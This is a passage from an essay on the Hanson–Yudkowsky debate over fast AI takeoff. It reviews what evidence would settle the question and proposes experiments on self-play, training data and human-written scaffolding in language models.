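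A reader who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky named two things that would change his mind. One was a fairly confident scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform. The replies to Byrnes showed that there is still no consensus on this. The other was long-run data showing that AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex. Model designs come close to meeting this condition, since DeepSeek-V3 is not very different from GPT-2, but complete products don't, because developers have added practice environments, grading guides and tools.

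Another reader listed findings that would make a fast takeoff more likely. One was that people differ in ability mainly because of how well they learn by trial and error, rather than how much they draw on human culture. Another was that computers can find patterns from much less information than people need. Language models count against a fast takeoff on the second point, since they are trained on far more text than any person could read. A third reader would have counted a lack of large improvement as evidence against foom if researchers had worked hard on networks that rewrite their own parameters and design.

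According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's side assumed that even a very fast AI could not quickly learn the facts people had gathered over centuries. In 2017 he wanted people to write down that assumption and watch for evidence against it. Language models have since learned many of those facts in a few months of training, but they learned them from human records, which does not show how long an AI would take to collect the facts again without those records.

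### Tests that researchers could run now

Developers could measure how well self-play can replace human text by repeating the Absolute Zero experiment with different amounts of text. They would train copies of a small model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the same collection, then let each copy invent and solve its own puzzles. If all the copies ended up at about the same level, the text would be a shortcut, like the Go knowledge that made KataGo faster to train. If the copies with less text stayed behind however long they practised, self-play could not replace the missing knowledge, at least with this method.

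A second experiment would compare text with experience directly. Researchers could remove every passage about things breaking from a model's training text, then let the model drop objects in a simulator. They would count how many drops it needed to answer questions about glass as accurately as a model that had read the missing passages. One problem is that programmers would have to write the simulator's rules for how glass breaks. A robot dropping real glasses would avoid this problem, but it would learn much more slowly.

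Silver and Sutton's example of outdated physics also suggests a test. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1900, let it request the results of experiments, and see whether it makes a discovery that people made later. Much less text survives from that period, so they would also need to train a model on an equal amount of modern text for comparison. If the modern model did well at ordinary reasoning and the pre-1900 model did not, the difference would probably come from the content of the text rather than the amount.

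Researchers could still test Hanson's first prediction more fairly than it has been tested so far. With Cycorp's cooperation, they could train three identical small models, adding Cyc's assertions to the training text of the first, an English translation of the assertions to that of the second, and the same amount of ordinary writing to that of the third. If either form of Cyc helped much more than the ordinary writing did, the assertions would contain something scarce on the Internet, and Hanson would have been right about their value even though developers ignored them.

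Testing Hanson's 2017 criterion requires only records that AI companies already have. For each new model, a company could count the instructions, grading guides and code that people, rather than AI, wrote for particular subjects, and compare the total with the number of different jobs the model does well. If Hanson is right, the amount of human writing per job will stay high as models learn to do more kinds of jobs. If it keeps falling instead, he would have the kind of evidence he asked for.
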